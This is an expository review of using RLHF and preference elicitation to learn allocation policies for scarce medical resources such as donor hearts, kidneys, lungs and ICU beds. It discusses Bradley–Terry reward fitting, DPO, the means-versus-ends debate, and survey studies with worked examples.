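# Learning Allocation Policies from Human Preferences: Methods, Reliability of Feedback and Failure Modes

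## From pairwise comparisons to an allocation policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a computer system towards a goal that people can recognise but find hard to write down. People compare pairs of options, a statistical model turns their choices into a numerical score, and a learning algorithm searches for behaviour that earns a high score. The method became well known through chatbots such as ChatGPT, where people judge which of two answers is better. Researchers have also proposed using it to decide who receives a donor heart, which patients a health worker telephones this week, and who gets the last free hospital bed. An allocation policy is a rule that makes such decisions repeatedly within a fixed budget. Most of the evidence on learning such policies from human preferences comes from simulations and surveys of lay people, not from policies in daily use.

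Suppose a transplant service wants to allocate hearts based on both the years of life a patient stands to gain and the years the patient has already waited. Few people could say how many extra years of life should count as much as one more year of waiting, but many more could say which of two patients should get a heart. RLHF tries to infer how much weight each factor should get from these comparisons.

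### The three steps

People compare options, and an algorithm uses their comparisons to fit a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. A second algorithm then optimises a policy, the rule that picks the action, against that reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to two groups that independently introduced "preference-based reinforcement learning" in 2011.

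The best-known early version is *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained programs on seven Atari games and eight simulated robot tasks without giving them the score. Contractors watched pairs of clips of a program's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and marked the better one, called them equal, or said that they could not compare them. A neural network learned to predict those choices, and its predictions served as the reward. These steps ran concurrently, so as the policy changed, contractors judged some of its new clips and the network learned from those judgements.

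About 700 comparisons brought the simulated robots close to what ordinary reinforcement learning achieved with the true score. Results on Atari were less consistent. With 5,500 human comparisons, the programs improved a good deal on most games but never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game confuse viewers. The team also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, using 900 comparisons collected in under an hour. No score for backflips existed, so the only way to test the result was to watch the robot. Allocation is more like the backflip than the Atari games, because there is no true score for a good distribution of hearts against which to check the learned score.

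In one check, they gathered all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. The network then learned only from clumsy early behaviour and rated later behaviour inaccurately. In Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to endless rallies.

Two years later, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to text. The team started from GPT-2, a language model already trained to predict the text of web pages, and asked people to pick the best of four continuations or summaries. Five thousand choices were enough to change the style of the continuations so that raters preferred them to the original model's 86% of the time. Summaries went less well. After 60,000 choices, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and the team suspected that some raters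 had used copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

Their objective contains a second term, which became standard in language work:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is the prompt, y the response, r the learned reward, π the policy in training and π₀ the fixed pretrained model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities under π have moved from those under π₀, and β sets how strongly this change is penalized. The penalty keeps the policy in the region where the learned reward is still accurate. In the style tasks, the raters judged only style, so the penalty also kept the text coherent.

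### Fitting a reward to comparisons

Getting from choices to scores takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each option has a score r, and the probability that a person prefers A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A ≻ B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

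The last expression is the logistic function of the difference, σ(r(A) − r(B)). Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches one when r(A) is much larger than r(B). Chess ratings convert rating differences into expected results in much the same way.

Take two patients. A would gain 10 years of life from the heart and has waited 1 year; B would gain 5 and has waited 5. Let the score be 0.2 for each life-year plus 0.15 for each year of waiting. Then

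r(A) = 0.2 × 10 + 0.15 × 1 = 2.15
r(B) = 0.2 × 5 + 0.15 × 5 = 1.75

The difference is 0.4, and 1 / (1 + exp(−0.4)) is about 0.60, so the model predicts that about six answers in ten favour A. It would predict an even split if B had waited about 7.7 years instead of 5.

In practice the weights are the unknowns and the answers are the data. Fitting means choosing the weights that make the following loss as small as possible over all recorded comparisons:

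loss = − Σ log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

If a respondent picks B, the loss under the weights above is −log 0.40, or 0.91, compared with 0.51 for a vote for A. To reduce the loss, the algorithm changes each weight in proportion to the probability it had assigned to A (0.60) and the difference between the patients on that feature (5 life-years in A's favour, 4 waiting years in B's). With a step size of 0.01, the weight on a life-year drops from 0.20 to 0.17 and the weight on a waiting year rises from 0.15 to 0.174. The predicted probability of A falls to 0.54. Repeated over many answers, these steps bring the weights to the values that best fit the whole set.

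When the options are stretches of behaviour instead of single patients, r(A) becomes the sum of the rewards along stretch A, and the formula stays the same. Christiano and colleagues corrected the formula by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, which limits the predicted probability to at most 0.95. They reasoned that people make mistakes at a steady rate, even when one option is clearly better.

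The size of the weights matters as well as their ratio. Doubling both weights leaves the order of the patients unchanged but raises the predicted probability of choosing A from 0.60 to 0.69. Larger weights therefore indicate more consistent answers. Small weights can mean that individual respondents waver, but they can equally mean that respondents disagree with each other. If six people in ten always choose A and four always choose B, their pooled answers look the same as those of ten people who each choose A with probability 0.60.

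No set of scores can also reproduce the answers of somebody who prefers patient A to B, B to C and C to A, because no patient could have the highest score. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) replaces the single score, for similar reasons of generality, with a preference margin. This is a function M(A, B) that is positive when A is preferable and satisfies M(A, B) = −M(B, A), so it can represent a cycle. However, scores remain the common choice. *UBP2* (2026), a method for getting more out of a limited number of comparisons, still fits Bradley–Terry scores to stretches of behaviour.

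### Stating the allocation problem

Besides a learned reward, an allocation policy needs a description of who competes for what, and over how long. For example, a clinic might have 20 patients and a nurse who has time to telephone two of them each week. *Fair Resource Allocation in Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (Tu, Adulyasak and colleagues, 2024) sets out a general form for such problems. A Markov decision process is a model of repeated decisions in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action. The paper's model has N of these processes, one for each person, which would run independently if they did not draw on the same resources.

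- States: person n is in a state sₙ, say well, at risk or ill. The state of the system is the list of everyone's states.
- Actions: for each person the policy picks an action aₙ, say call or do not call. One action, the idle one, uses no resources, so that a permitted choice always exists. The chance of moving to a new state depends on the person's present state and on the action.
- Budget constraint: action aₙ uses an amount dₖ(aₙ) of resource k, and at every step the total over all people, Σₙ dₖ(aₙ), must not exceed the supply bₖ. For the nurse this is simply "no more than two calls".
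- Horizon: the number of steps over which results count. Tu and colleagues let it run for ever and multiply a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below one.

Each person then has a value Vₙ, their expected discounted sum of rewards under the policy. The goal is to find a policy that maximizes W(V₁, …, V_N), where W is a social welfare function that combines these values into one number. With a single resource and a yes-or-no choice for each person, the model becomes a restless bandit, which is common in studies of health calls.

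When hearts are allocated over time, the best patient to treat first can differ from the one preferred in a single comparison. Suppose one heart arrives this month and another next month, and that B will be too ill for surgery by then while A can wait. Giving the first heart to A, who has the higher score, yields a reward of 2.15 and leaves the second heart without a recipient. Giving the first heart to B and the second to A yields 1.75 + 0.9 × 2.15, or about 3.69, with a discount factor of 0.9. The policy that maximises the learned reward therefore treats B first, even though most respondents preferred A to B. The comparisons supply only the scores, so the optimiser has to account for later hearts and changes in the patients' health.

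Planning ahead in this way takes a lot of computation. If each of 20 patients can be in one of three states, the whole clinic has about 3.5 billion possible states, and in each of them the nurse has 190 ways to choose two patients. Most problems of realistic size are too large to solve exactly, so researchers use reinforcement learning or ranking rules that approximate the best policy. If the patients are interchangeable, we only need to count how many are in each state, which reduces the 3.5 billion states to 231.

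Choosing how W combines people's scores is separate from choosing how to score each person. A sum or average ranks a policy that gives two people 10 and 2 above one that gives them 5 and 5. The generalised Gini function, which Tu and colleagues use, sorts people from worst off to best off and puts the largest weights on the worst off. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the unequal result is worth 3.6 and the equal one 5, so the order reverses. Their main theorem shows that this conflict disappears when all the processes are identical, because a policy that maximises the average and treats interchangeable people alike is then also best under every generalised Gini function. This result is useful for their experiments on replacing simulated machines, but patients differ in how much they gain from help, so the choice of W matters for them. Tu, Adulyasak and Delage (2026), in *Fair Policy Optimization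 in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, have since extended the model to one large process that shares its resources with a population of small ones.

Human judgement can enter this model in two places. In a case-level comparison, respondents choose which of two people should receive the resource, and their answers yield scores for individuals. In an outcome-level comparison, respondents choose the better of two sets of overall results, and their answers yield a score for the results as a whole. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) uses outcome-level comparisons, fitting weights to the answers of 26 respondents and then training a policy in a simulator.

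### What changes when the method leaves chat

A chatbot can give one user a good answer without taking anything away from the next. Its training objective is an average over prompts, and the best response to one prompt does not depend on the others. Under a budget, each decision depends on the others. Candidate B, with a score of 1.75, receives the heart if the next candidate scores 1.5 but not if the higher-scoring A is on the list, even though nothing about B has changed.

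The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between scores, so comparisons cannot fix the scores' zero point. This is harmless in chat, because adding to the reward any quantity that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) show in *Direct Preference Optimization*. But it matters when patients at different hospitals compete for a scarce resource. If respondents at two hospitals each compare only their own patients, a flexible reward model can place one hospital's scores anywhere relative to the other's, yet a shared supply of hearts forces the policy to compare patients across the two. The zero point also determines whether helping more people counts as an improvement. If we subtract 3 from both scores in the example, A scores −0.85 and B scores −1.25. The predicted answers stay the same, but a policy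 that maximizes the sum of scores now does best by leaving both hearts unused, if an unused heart counts as zero. The usual two-patient question addresses neither problem, so designers can add some questions that compare patients across hospitals and some that include the option of giving the resource to nobody.

Allocation results also take longer to observe. Raters of chat answers can see the whole answer when they judge it, and the contractors who judged Atari clips took three to five seconds per pair. The results of an allocation appear after months or years, and no one ever observes how people who were refused the resource would have fared with it. The ten life-years that A stands to gain are therefore a forecast of the difference between two futures, at most one of which will happen. Respondents compare these forecasts, so any forecast error enters the reward and can't be detected from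 their answers.

Ziegler and colleagues trained each policy on two million episodes, each consisting of a prompt and a response. A transplant service cannot try out two million allocations of hearts, so it has to train a policy in a simulator or on past records. This limit matters because the failure in Pong was fixed by continuing to collect comparisons as the policy changed. Fresh comparisons also helped with summarisation, the harder of the text tasks, where raters preferred the summaries of a policy trained with them 71% of the time, but they made no difference for simple changes of style. In allocation, people can also keep judging new behaviour, but only as the simulator represents it. Checking whether the simulator is right requires off-policy evaluation, which estimates how a new policy would perform from data gathered under a different one.

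Chat training also has a reference policy that allocation usually lacks. The pretrained model π₀ already writes fluent text, and the KL penalty keeps the new policy close to it. In a hospital, the obvious substitute is current practice, but an official rule that always gives the heart to the top-ranked patient assigns every other choice a probability of zero. Any policy that sometimes departs from the rule then incurs an infinite penalty, so designers would first have to modify the rule to give other choices some probability. Staying close to the rule is also a doubtful aim if the new policy is being developed because people are dissatisfied with the rule. But dropping the penalty removes one of the limits on reward overoptimisation, in which further optimisation raises the learned reward while the result that people wanted gets worse.

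### Neighbouring methods

Unlike RLHF, which starts from people's answers, inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines it as inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour. For heart allocation, it would look for the weights that make surgeons' past choices the best available. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) identified the central difficulty, which is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour. Kaufmann and colleagues add that the method needs good demonstrations, struggles to do better than the demonstrator, and relies on what people do, which may differ from what they want a machine to do. With comparisons, researchers can at least ask people about choices they never faced in practice.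 But survey respondents face no consequences for their answers, while a surgeon's decision affects a patient.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) keeps the comparisons and does away with the separate reward. Rafailov and colleagues begin with the penalised objective from chat training, whose best policy has a known form:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x). Computing Z(x) is expensive, but the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two responses to the same prompt, and in the difference Z(x) cancels. What is left is a loss that contains the policy and no reward model:

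loss = − Σ log σ(β log[π(preferred)/π₀(preferred)] − β log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)])

One round of ordinary supervised training then replaces the reward model and the reinforcement learning. In tests on sentiment, summaries and dialogue, with models of up to six billion parameters, this method matched or beat the one it replaces. It suits allocation less well. It needs a reference policy with sensible probabilities, and its loss doesn't account for patients who will arrive later. It also produces only an implicit reward, which is tied to one policy and one reference. If a service has fitted an explicit reward, it can use that reward to optimise a new policy when the supply of donor hearts changes, without asking respondents for more comparisons.

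The older alternative is a hand-written objective. *A Survey on Applications of Reinforcement Learning in Spatial Resource Allocation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) covers a large literature in which a planner decides what the reward function counts, such as costs, distances or waiting times, and the algorithm maximises it. People can inspect such an objective and see which number they disagree with, but the designer has to get the numbers right unaided. Kaufmann and colleagues collect cases from games in which designers got them wrong, including one where a program quit a game early to avoid negative rewards. A learned reward also depends on choices made in advance. In the two-patient example, respondents set the weights, but somebody else had already decided that only life-years and waiting time would be weighted.

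*Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) works in the opposite direction, using allocation theory to improve the training of language models. The "resource" in the paper is the reward itself, and the recipients are pieces of training data, such as long and short answers or questions about helpfulness and harmlessness. Each share is the gap in reward between the preferred and the rejected response, and the training objective favours gaps of similar size across the data. The paper drops the budget constraint because rewards can be treated as an infinite resource, and it tests the result on chat benchmarks. No person in this set-up receives or forgoes anything, but the paper's starting observation also applies to allocation among people. A reward model that ranks every pair correctly can still score the worse answer to one question above the better answer to another,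 which is the same problem as with the two hospitals whose patients nobody compared.

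## Comparing patients or comparing results

Designers who want to learn an allocation policy from people must first decide what to ask them. They can ask people to compare two patients (a case-level comparison), compare two sets of results (an outcome-level comparison), or assign a numerical reward to each action. The same person's answers to these questions can lead to different policies.

In *A reinforcement learning model for AI-based decision support in skin cancer* (Barata, Rotemberg and colleagues, 2023), three dermatologists agreed on a table that gave a numerical reward or penalty for each combination of true and predicted diagnosis. The penalty for missing a melanoma was larger than for missing other skin cancers. A model trained on this table detected 79.5% of the melanomas in a test set, compared with 61.4% for the ordinary model it started from. Such a table is easy to inspect,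 but it isn't always the best use of expert judgement. Ten experts supplied both reward tables and simple probability thresholds for treatment. In one test, the thresholds led to mismanagement of 5.2% of malignant lesions, compared with 13.4% for the reward tables. The study also left out patients' preferences.

In another test, on people with many moles, the reward-trained model chose to monitor 3,045 of 7,320 benign lesions. The model had no limit on follow-up appointments, so the experts never had to say who should get one if there were too few. Allocation policies must set those priorities, and most researchers in this area have used comparisons to do so.

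### Choosing between two patients

*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) is about kidney exchange, where some choices between patients are unavoidable. Many people who need a kidney know somebody willing to donate but medically incompatible. In an exchange, these patient-donor pairs swap donors, two at a time or in longer loops, and an algorithm looks for the set of swaps that yields the most transplants. Several sets often tie. Suppose one pair has a patient with blood type A and a donor with type B, and two other pairs have the reverse. Only one of those two can swap with the first pair, and the number of transplants is the same either way. Freedman and colleagues used survey answers to break such ties.

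The team began by asking 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, to name four patient attributes that should affect priority and four that should not. Workers named age 80 times as an attribute that should count, health-related behaviour such as diet and drug use 53 times, and general health 44 times. Age had an advantage because the instructions gave it as an example. Having dependents came fourth with 18 mentions, and the team dropped it and every attribute mentioned less often.

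Each of the remaining attributes had two values. Patients were 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. This gives eight profiles and 28 pairs. Another 289 workers judged all 28 pairs, choosing which of two fictional patients should receive a single kidney. The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank won 94.0% of comparisons, and the same patient with skin cancer in remission won 76.8%. The healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank won 56.1%, more than the 30-year-old who had five drinks a day and skin cancer in remission, who won 43.5%.

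The team estimated one weight for each profile from these choices. Because everyone judged every pair, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks the profiles in the same order as their win rates. The exchange algorithm first maximises the number of transplants and uses the weights only to choose between solutions with the same number. In simulations, the results depended on the order of the profiles but hardly on the exact weights. The priorities mainly affected patient–donor pairs with hard-to-match combinations of blood types, whose chances of a match rose or fell considerably depending on the patient's profile. Freedman and colleagues call this a proof of concept and say that real use would require medical experts, policymakers and participants in the exchange.

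The rule that more transplants always beat fewer came from the researchers, not from the survey. They consider a choice between a three-way swap and a two-way swap and pick the larger one whatever the patients' attributes. This is a judgement about results, and probably the most important one in the system. The survey question also described a waiting list with one kidney to give away. In an exchange, however, every patient brings a donor, so choosing one patient also changes which kidneys are available to others.

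### How the US lung score got its weights

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which makes the rules for sharing donated organs in the United States, asked people about attributes rather than about patients. Its old lung rules put candidates into classes with hard boundaries, such as being inside or outside a circle around the donor hospital. OPTN (2021) describes replacing these classes with a composite score that adds up points for each candidate's characteristics, which meant someone had to decide how much each characteristic should count.

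One source of advice was the analytic hierarchy process, which turns judgements of relative importance into weights. *Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Alcorn, 2020) reports the results. Participants saw two attributes, such as medical urgency and survival after the transplant, and rated how much more important one was than the other, from 1 (equal) to 9 (extreme). The question described no particular patients, but Zilberstein and colleagues group it with case-level questions because it concerns how to choose recipients, not what those choices achieve.

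In its standard form, the method treats each rating as a ratio between two weights. Suppose a participant rates urgency 3 against survival, survival 2 against efficient placement, and urgency 6 against placement. Weights in the ratio 6 : 2 : 1 fit all three answers, so urgency gets 67%, survival 22% and placement 11%. If the last rating had been 4, no weights would fit all three exactly. The method would then take the weights from the principal eigenvector of the table of ratios, a compromise between the conflicting answers.

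Of the exercise's 196 participants, 44% were transplant hospital professionals and 31% were in the patient group, mostly recipients and their relatives. Participants took eight minutes on average. With each demographic group weighted equally, priority for patients under 18 came first at 22%, followed by post-transplant survival at 19%, and urgency and biological difficulty of matching at 18% each. Having previously donated an organ got 11% and placement efficiency 10%. In the lung committee's own answers, urgency came first, at 27%.

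An attribute's importance is hard to judge without knowing how much the attribute varies. OPTN commissioned a separate analysis of past allocations to estimate the weights implicit in the old rules. The analysis gave proximity a weight of 81%, but only because it compared a candidate at the donor hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away. With more realistic distances, the weight was far lower. Similarly, survey participants had to weigh putting the sickest candidates first against favouring those likely to survive at least a year after surgery, without knowing how much the candidates differed in either respect. One participant commented that they did not quite understand the survival option. Another objected to the either-or choice, saying that what matters is the survival benefit, the difference between living with and without a transplant.

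The survey informed the final weights but did not determine them. The committee prepared to repeat the exercise that October, and the results could help inform the weights (OPTN, 2020). A dashboard let users change the weights and see how the order of candidates changed (OPTN, 2021). In the score presented in *Changes in Lung Allocation* (Lease, 2021), expected one-year survival on the waiting list and expected five-year survival after a transplant each get 25% of the points. The survey participants also weighted urgency and survival almost equally, but they gave each less weight and judged survival to one year, not five. Valapour et al. attribute two other weights, 15% for candidate biology and 20% for patient access, to repeated analyses of past allocations. UNOS, which operates the network, says that both methods contributed to the new policy.

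### Means and ends

Zilberstein and colleagues think that the whole approach starts from the wrong question. They argue that it confuses means with ends, a distinction they credit to earlier work on kidney exchange by Dickerson and Sandholm. Laid out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. People care about an allocation system because of what it achieves, such as longer lives, fewer deaths and fair access.
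2. Giving an organ to one patient instead of another is a means to those results.
3. The effect of each choice depends on facts that a two-patient question leaves out, including who will arrive next and what will happen to the patient who misses out.
4. Respondents have to guess these facts, so their answers mix their values with their guesses.
5. An optimiser with good data can predict the effects better than respondents can.
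6. People should therefore judge the results, and an optimiser should find the policy that best achieves them.

Suppose a hospital has one intensive-care bed. Every four weeks, four patients of type A and four of type B need it. Every patient who gets the bed survives. Without it, an A patient has a 40% risk of dying and a B patient a 20% risk. An A patient needs the bed for four weeks and a B patient for one.

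Suppose we ask a respondent who wants as few deaths as possible which of two patients, A or B, should have the bed. She will probably say A, who is in greater danger. A policy that follows her answer treats one A patient every four weeks and leaves three As and four Bs untreated, for 3 × 0.4 + 4 × 0.2 = 2.0 expected deaths. A policy that puts B patients first treats all four Bs and leaves the four As untreated, for 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 expected deaths. If we show her the two totals instead, she chooses the second policy.

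A planner can add up case-level scores over time, as in the earlier example with two hearts in consecutive months, so Zilberstein and colleagues go too far when they also claim that questions about individual decisions yield no objective for optimising a policy. But the sum can mislead, because comparisons don't determine the zero point of the scores. Suppose 95% of respondents choose A over B, which puts A's score 2.94 above B's. If B scores 0.5, treating one A patient (3.44) beats treating four B patients (2.0), but if B scores 1.5, treating the four B patients (6.0) beats treating the one A patient (4.44).

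We could fix the question by telling the respondent how long each patient needs the bed, and she might then choose B. But real policies have many such side effects, and if the question described them all, she would have to work out the best allocation herself, which is the optimiser's job.

### Learning what people want from heart transplants

To put the argument into practice, Zilberstein and colleagues described the results of a heart allocation policy with six measures, which they chose with clinical experts:

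- Life-years gained per donor heart, compared with staying on the waiting list.
- One-year survival among listed patients who do not receive a transplant.
- The share of listed patients who receive a transplant within a year.
- The transplant rate for patients from economically distressed communities.
- The transplant rate for patients who are hard to match, because they have blood type O or antibodies that rule out many donors.
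- The average distance a heart travels, where less is better.

Each question shows the six figures for two hypothetical policies, and the participant picks one policy or marks the pair as too close to call. The model assumes that a person's utility is a weighted sum, u(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w₆x₆, where each measure xᵢ runs from 0 to 1 and the weights wᵢ are non-negative and add up to one.

An algorithm chooses each question based on the earlier answers, starting with a cutting-plane phase. In a simple case with two measures, life-years has weight w and waiting-list survival has weight 1 − w, where w is between 0 and 1. The algorithm first tests w = 0.5 by constructing two policies that would be equally good at that weight, one 0.1 better on life-years and the other 0.1 better on survival. If the person prefers more life-years, w must be above 0.5. The next question tests a value near the middle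 of the remaining range, such as 0.75, by offering a choice between a gain of 0.1 in life-years and a gain of 0.3 in survival. If the person now prefers survival, w is between 0.5 and 0.75.

With six measures, each answer slices off part of a five-dimensional region of possible weights. The algorithm finds the region's analytic centre, a point well away from all its boundaries, and constructs two policies that tie at that point and differ in the direction where the weights are most uncertain. This works quickly at first, but it can stall before the region is small enough, and nobody can say in advance how many questions it will take. After at most 30 questions, the algorithm therefore switches to a sieving phase:

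1. It lays out millions of hypothetical sets of results, so densely that one lies close to every possible set of weights. All have the same overall length as vectors, so a person's favourite is the one whose proportions match her weights. Finding her favourite thus means finding her weights.
2. It takes the candidate closest to the current estimate as the leader and deletes every candidate that could not beat it under any weights still possible.
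3. It draws a small random sample of the remaining candidates, adds the leader, and has the person sort them through pairwise questions. The winner becomes the new leader.
4. It uses the sorted order to infer answers to questions it has not asked. If P beats Q, for instance, then any candidate that falls short of P in the same proportions as Q does must also lose to P. The algorithm deletes all such candidates.
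5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until few candidates remain, and a last round of questions finds the favourite.

In the basic version of the sieve, each round removes at least half of the candidates on average, which limits the expected number of questions. This guarantee assumes that the answers contain no errors. In simulations with random errors, the combined method was 30% more accurate than another method that needed about as many questions. But for the highest noise level they tried, Zilberstein and colleagues report only that its error stayed below 0.35, while the target was 0.05.

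The team sent the survey to members of academic communities. Twenty-six people finished it, each answering between 17 and 74 questions (39.8 on average), plus ten more to test the result. The study excluded another 22 who quit after an average of 8.3 questions. Of the 26, 14 had a doctorate and 15 lived in the US Northeast. The paper notes that 26 is comparable to the number of large US transplant centres, but it does not report whether any participant was a clinician or a transplant patient. The team combined the answers by averaging everyone's weights, one of several possible rules, which is equivalent to maximising the sum of their utilities.

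The team then used the averaged weights as the objective for an allocation policy. Using records from January to March 2019, they computed the best allocation possible with full knowledge of the future and trained a neural network to imitate it without that knowledge. They tested the policy in a simulator on data from April to December 2019, comparing it with the current US rules, which rank patients in 68 tiers, and with a greedy policy that gives each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most life-years. A policy's competitive ratio is its utility divided by the utility attainable with perfect foresight.

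| Measure | Mean weight | Current policy | Greedy | Optimised | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years gained per heart | 0.37 | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| One-year survival without a transplant | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant within one year | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, distressed communities | 0.09 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
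| Transplant rate, hard-to-match patients | 0.10 | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Miles per heart | 0.04 | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Utility | | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Competitive ratio | | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

Most of the rise from 0.66 to 0.95 has little to do with outcome-level questions. The greedy policy, which uses none of the survey's weights, already reaches 0.92. On the range the study used for life-years, 5 to 22 per heart, the gain in that one measure accounts for about nine-tenths of the optimised policy's advantage over the current rules. The elicited weights mainly raise the transplant rate for the two disadvantaged groups, and they reduce life-years by about 0.1 per heart compared with the greedy policy. The current rules came from experts rather than a case-level survey, and the study asked its participants no case-level questions, so it cannot show whether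 such questions would have led to a worse policy.

The ratios also depend on the arbitrary zero point of the utility scale. If we subtract 0.2 from every utility in the table, the current policy's ratio falls to 0.41 and the optimised policy's to 0.91. The order of the policies does not change, so it is more informative than the ratios.

### Choosing questions to find a good policy

Freedman and colleagues could ask about every pair of profiles because they had only eight profiles. With six two-valued attributes instead of three, there would be 64 profiles and 2,016 pairs. Surveys with more attributes therefore need a way to select questions, and the best selection depends on how the answers will be used. Zilberstein and colleagues want accurate weights that planners can reuse when the supply of hearts changes. A hospital that only has to pick from a fixed list of policies can stop asking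 questions earlier, because many different weights may lead to the same choice.

Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, tested a method for this narrower task. The method keeps track of all the weights that are consistent with a person's answers, with some allowance for mistakes. It judges each policy by its utility under the least favourable of those weights, and recommends the policy for which this guaranteed utility is highest. To choose the next question, it looks one step ahead and solves

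max over questions, min over answers, max over policies, min over weights: u · x

where u stands for the weights and x for a policy's results. In words, it asks the question that will secure the best guarantee even if the person gives the least helpful answer.

Johnston and colleagues studied the allocation of critical-care beds during the COVID-19 pandemic. They generated 25 policies that scored patients by age and days waited, and simulated their results with UK data from April to July 2020. Participants saw the life-years saved, the overall survival rate, and the survival rate and chance of getting a bed for each of six age groups. Every option was the simulated result of a specific policy, whereas the hypothetical results in the heart study did not have to be achievable. That study's example question compares waiting-list survival of 53.5% and 67.4%, but the policies in its simulator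 all produced rates between 87.3% and 87.6%. Participants gave this measure more than a quarter of the total weight, although it barely helps to choose between the policies.

Each of the 193 participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk, answered ten questions chosen by the robust method and ten chosen at random, with three unrelated puzzles in between. Half got the random questions first. Participants then compared the policies recommended from each set of answers. Of the 155 people who had a preference, 94 chose the robust method's recommendation and 61 the other, which is the 21-percentage-point advantage the paper reports. About a fifth of all participants were indifferent, in some cases because the two recommendations were identical.

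This is better evidence than a simulation with invented preferences, because real people judged the final recommendations. It shows that well-chosen questions help, but not that either recommendation was a participant's favourite among the 25 policies. Preferences also varied considerably, with 128 participants each giving a sequence of answers to the robust questions that nobody else gave. About half said they worked in healthcare, and Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that the others may have lacked the knowledge to judge such policies.

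### Can people judge totals?

Questions about outcomes help only if people understand the figures. Johnston and colleagues calculated two measures of inequality between age groups but hid them from participants because the measures were hard to interpret. The algorithm still used them, so participants' answers affected the weight given to measures they never saw. Participants took an average of 6.5 minutes to complete the whole survey, which included 21 comparisons with up to 14 figures per policy. Some participants may have looked at only a few of the figures.

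Some of the heart measures are also easy to misread. One-year survival on the waiting list covers only patients who do not get a transplant. A policy can raise it by transplanting the sickest patients, who are then no longer counted, even if they die soon after surgery. This measure seems to be wrong in the published example question. For one policy, the question lists 3,857 transplants and 2,324 waiting-list deaths a year, and the percentages beside them imply that both are shares of about 5,000 patients. But the two numbers add up to 6,181, which is more than the total number of patients. Applying the same percentage to only the roughly 1,150 patients without a transplant, as the definition requires, would give about 530 deaths. Participants who relied on the larger number may have given waiting-list survival too much weight.

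Case-level questions are easier to picture, but the comments on the lung survey show that simple-looking questions about priorities can confuse people too. We can't say which type of question people answer more reliably without a study that asks the same respondents both types and tests their understanding.

### Is a weighted sum enough?

A linear utility gives one more percentage point of survival the same value at 55% as at 95%. It cannot express a minimum, such as a transplant rate below which no group should fall. It also treats a higher rate for a disadvantaged group as better even when that group already has the highest rate, so it represents priority for the group rather than equality.

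Zilberstein and colleagues defend the assumption partly on the grounds that it limits the number of questions needed. They prove that if utilities can take any form in which more is better, this number can grow exponentially with the number of measures. That makes fully general utilities impractical when there are many measures. But with six measures, the construction in their proof uses only 20 critical sets of results, so it does not show that a somewhat richer model would have required too many questions here.

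The other defence is that the linear model predicts well. On the ten test questions, it matched participants' answers 75.8% of the time, or 80.0% excluding answers of "too close to call". The figure rises to 93.6% if errors of up to 0.1 in utility count as matches. That margin is generous, since the optimised policy beats the greedy one by only 0.011. Some mismatches may come from participants who would answer differently if asked again, which the paper does not measure.

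The team also checked whether language models could predict better than the linear model, since they can pick up thresholds and exceptions that a weighted sum misses. Thirteen participants had explained some of their choices in writing. Three language models predicted these participants' test answers from their earlier answers and explanations, and were right 64.6% to 73.1% of the time. When the prompt also included the linear model's weights and prediction, the best language model reached 79.2%, compared with 82.3% for the linear model, a difference of four of the 130 test answers. The test gives no reason to replace the linear model with a language model, but it is too small to show that people's preferences are linear.

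### What patients are owed

The means-and-ends argument first assumes that people care about an allocation system for its results, but some people care about other things instead or as well. A respondent may think that a hospital owes its bed to the person in greatest danger, even if more people would survive if the bed went to others. In the example with A and B patients, she can't express this view if the table lists only deaths. If she chooses the policy with 2.0 deaths, the model will treat her choice as a preference for more deaths or as a mistake.

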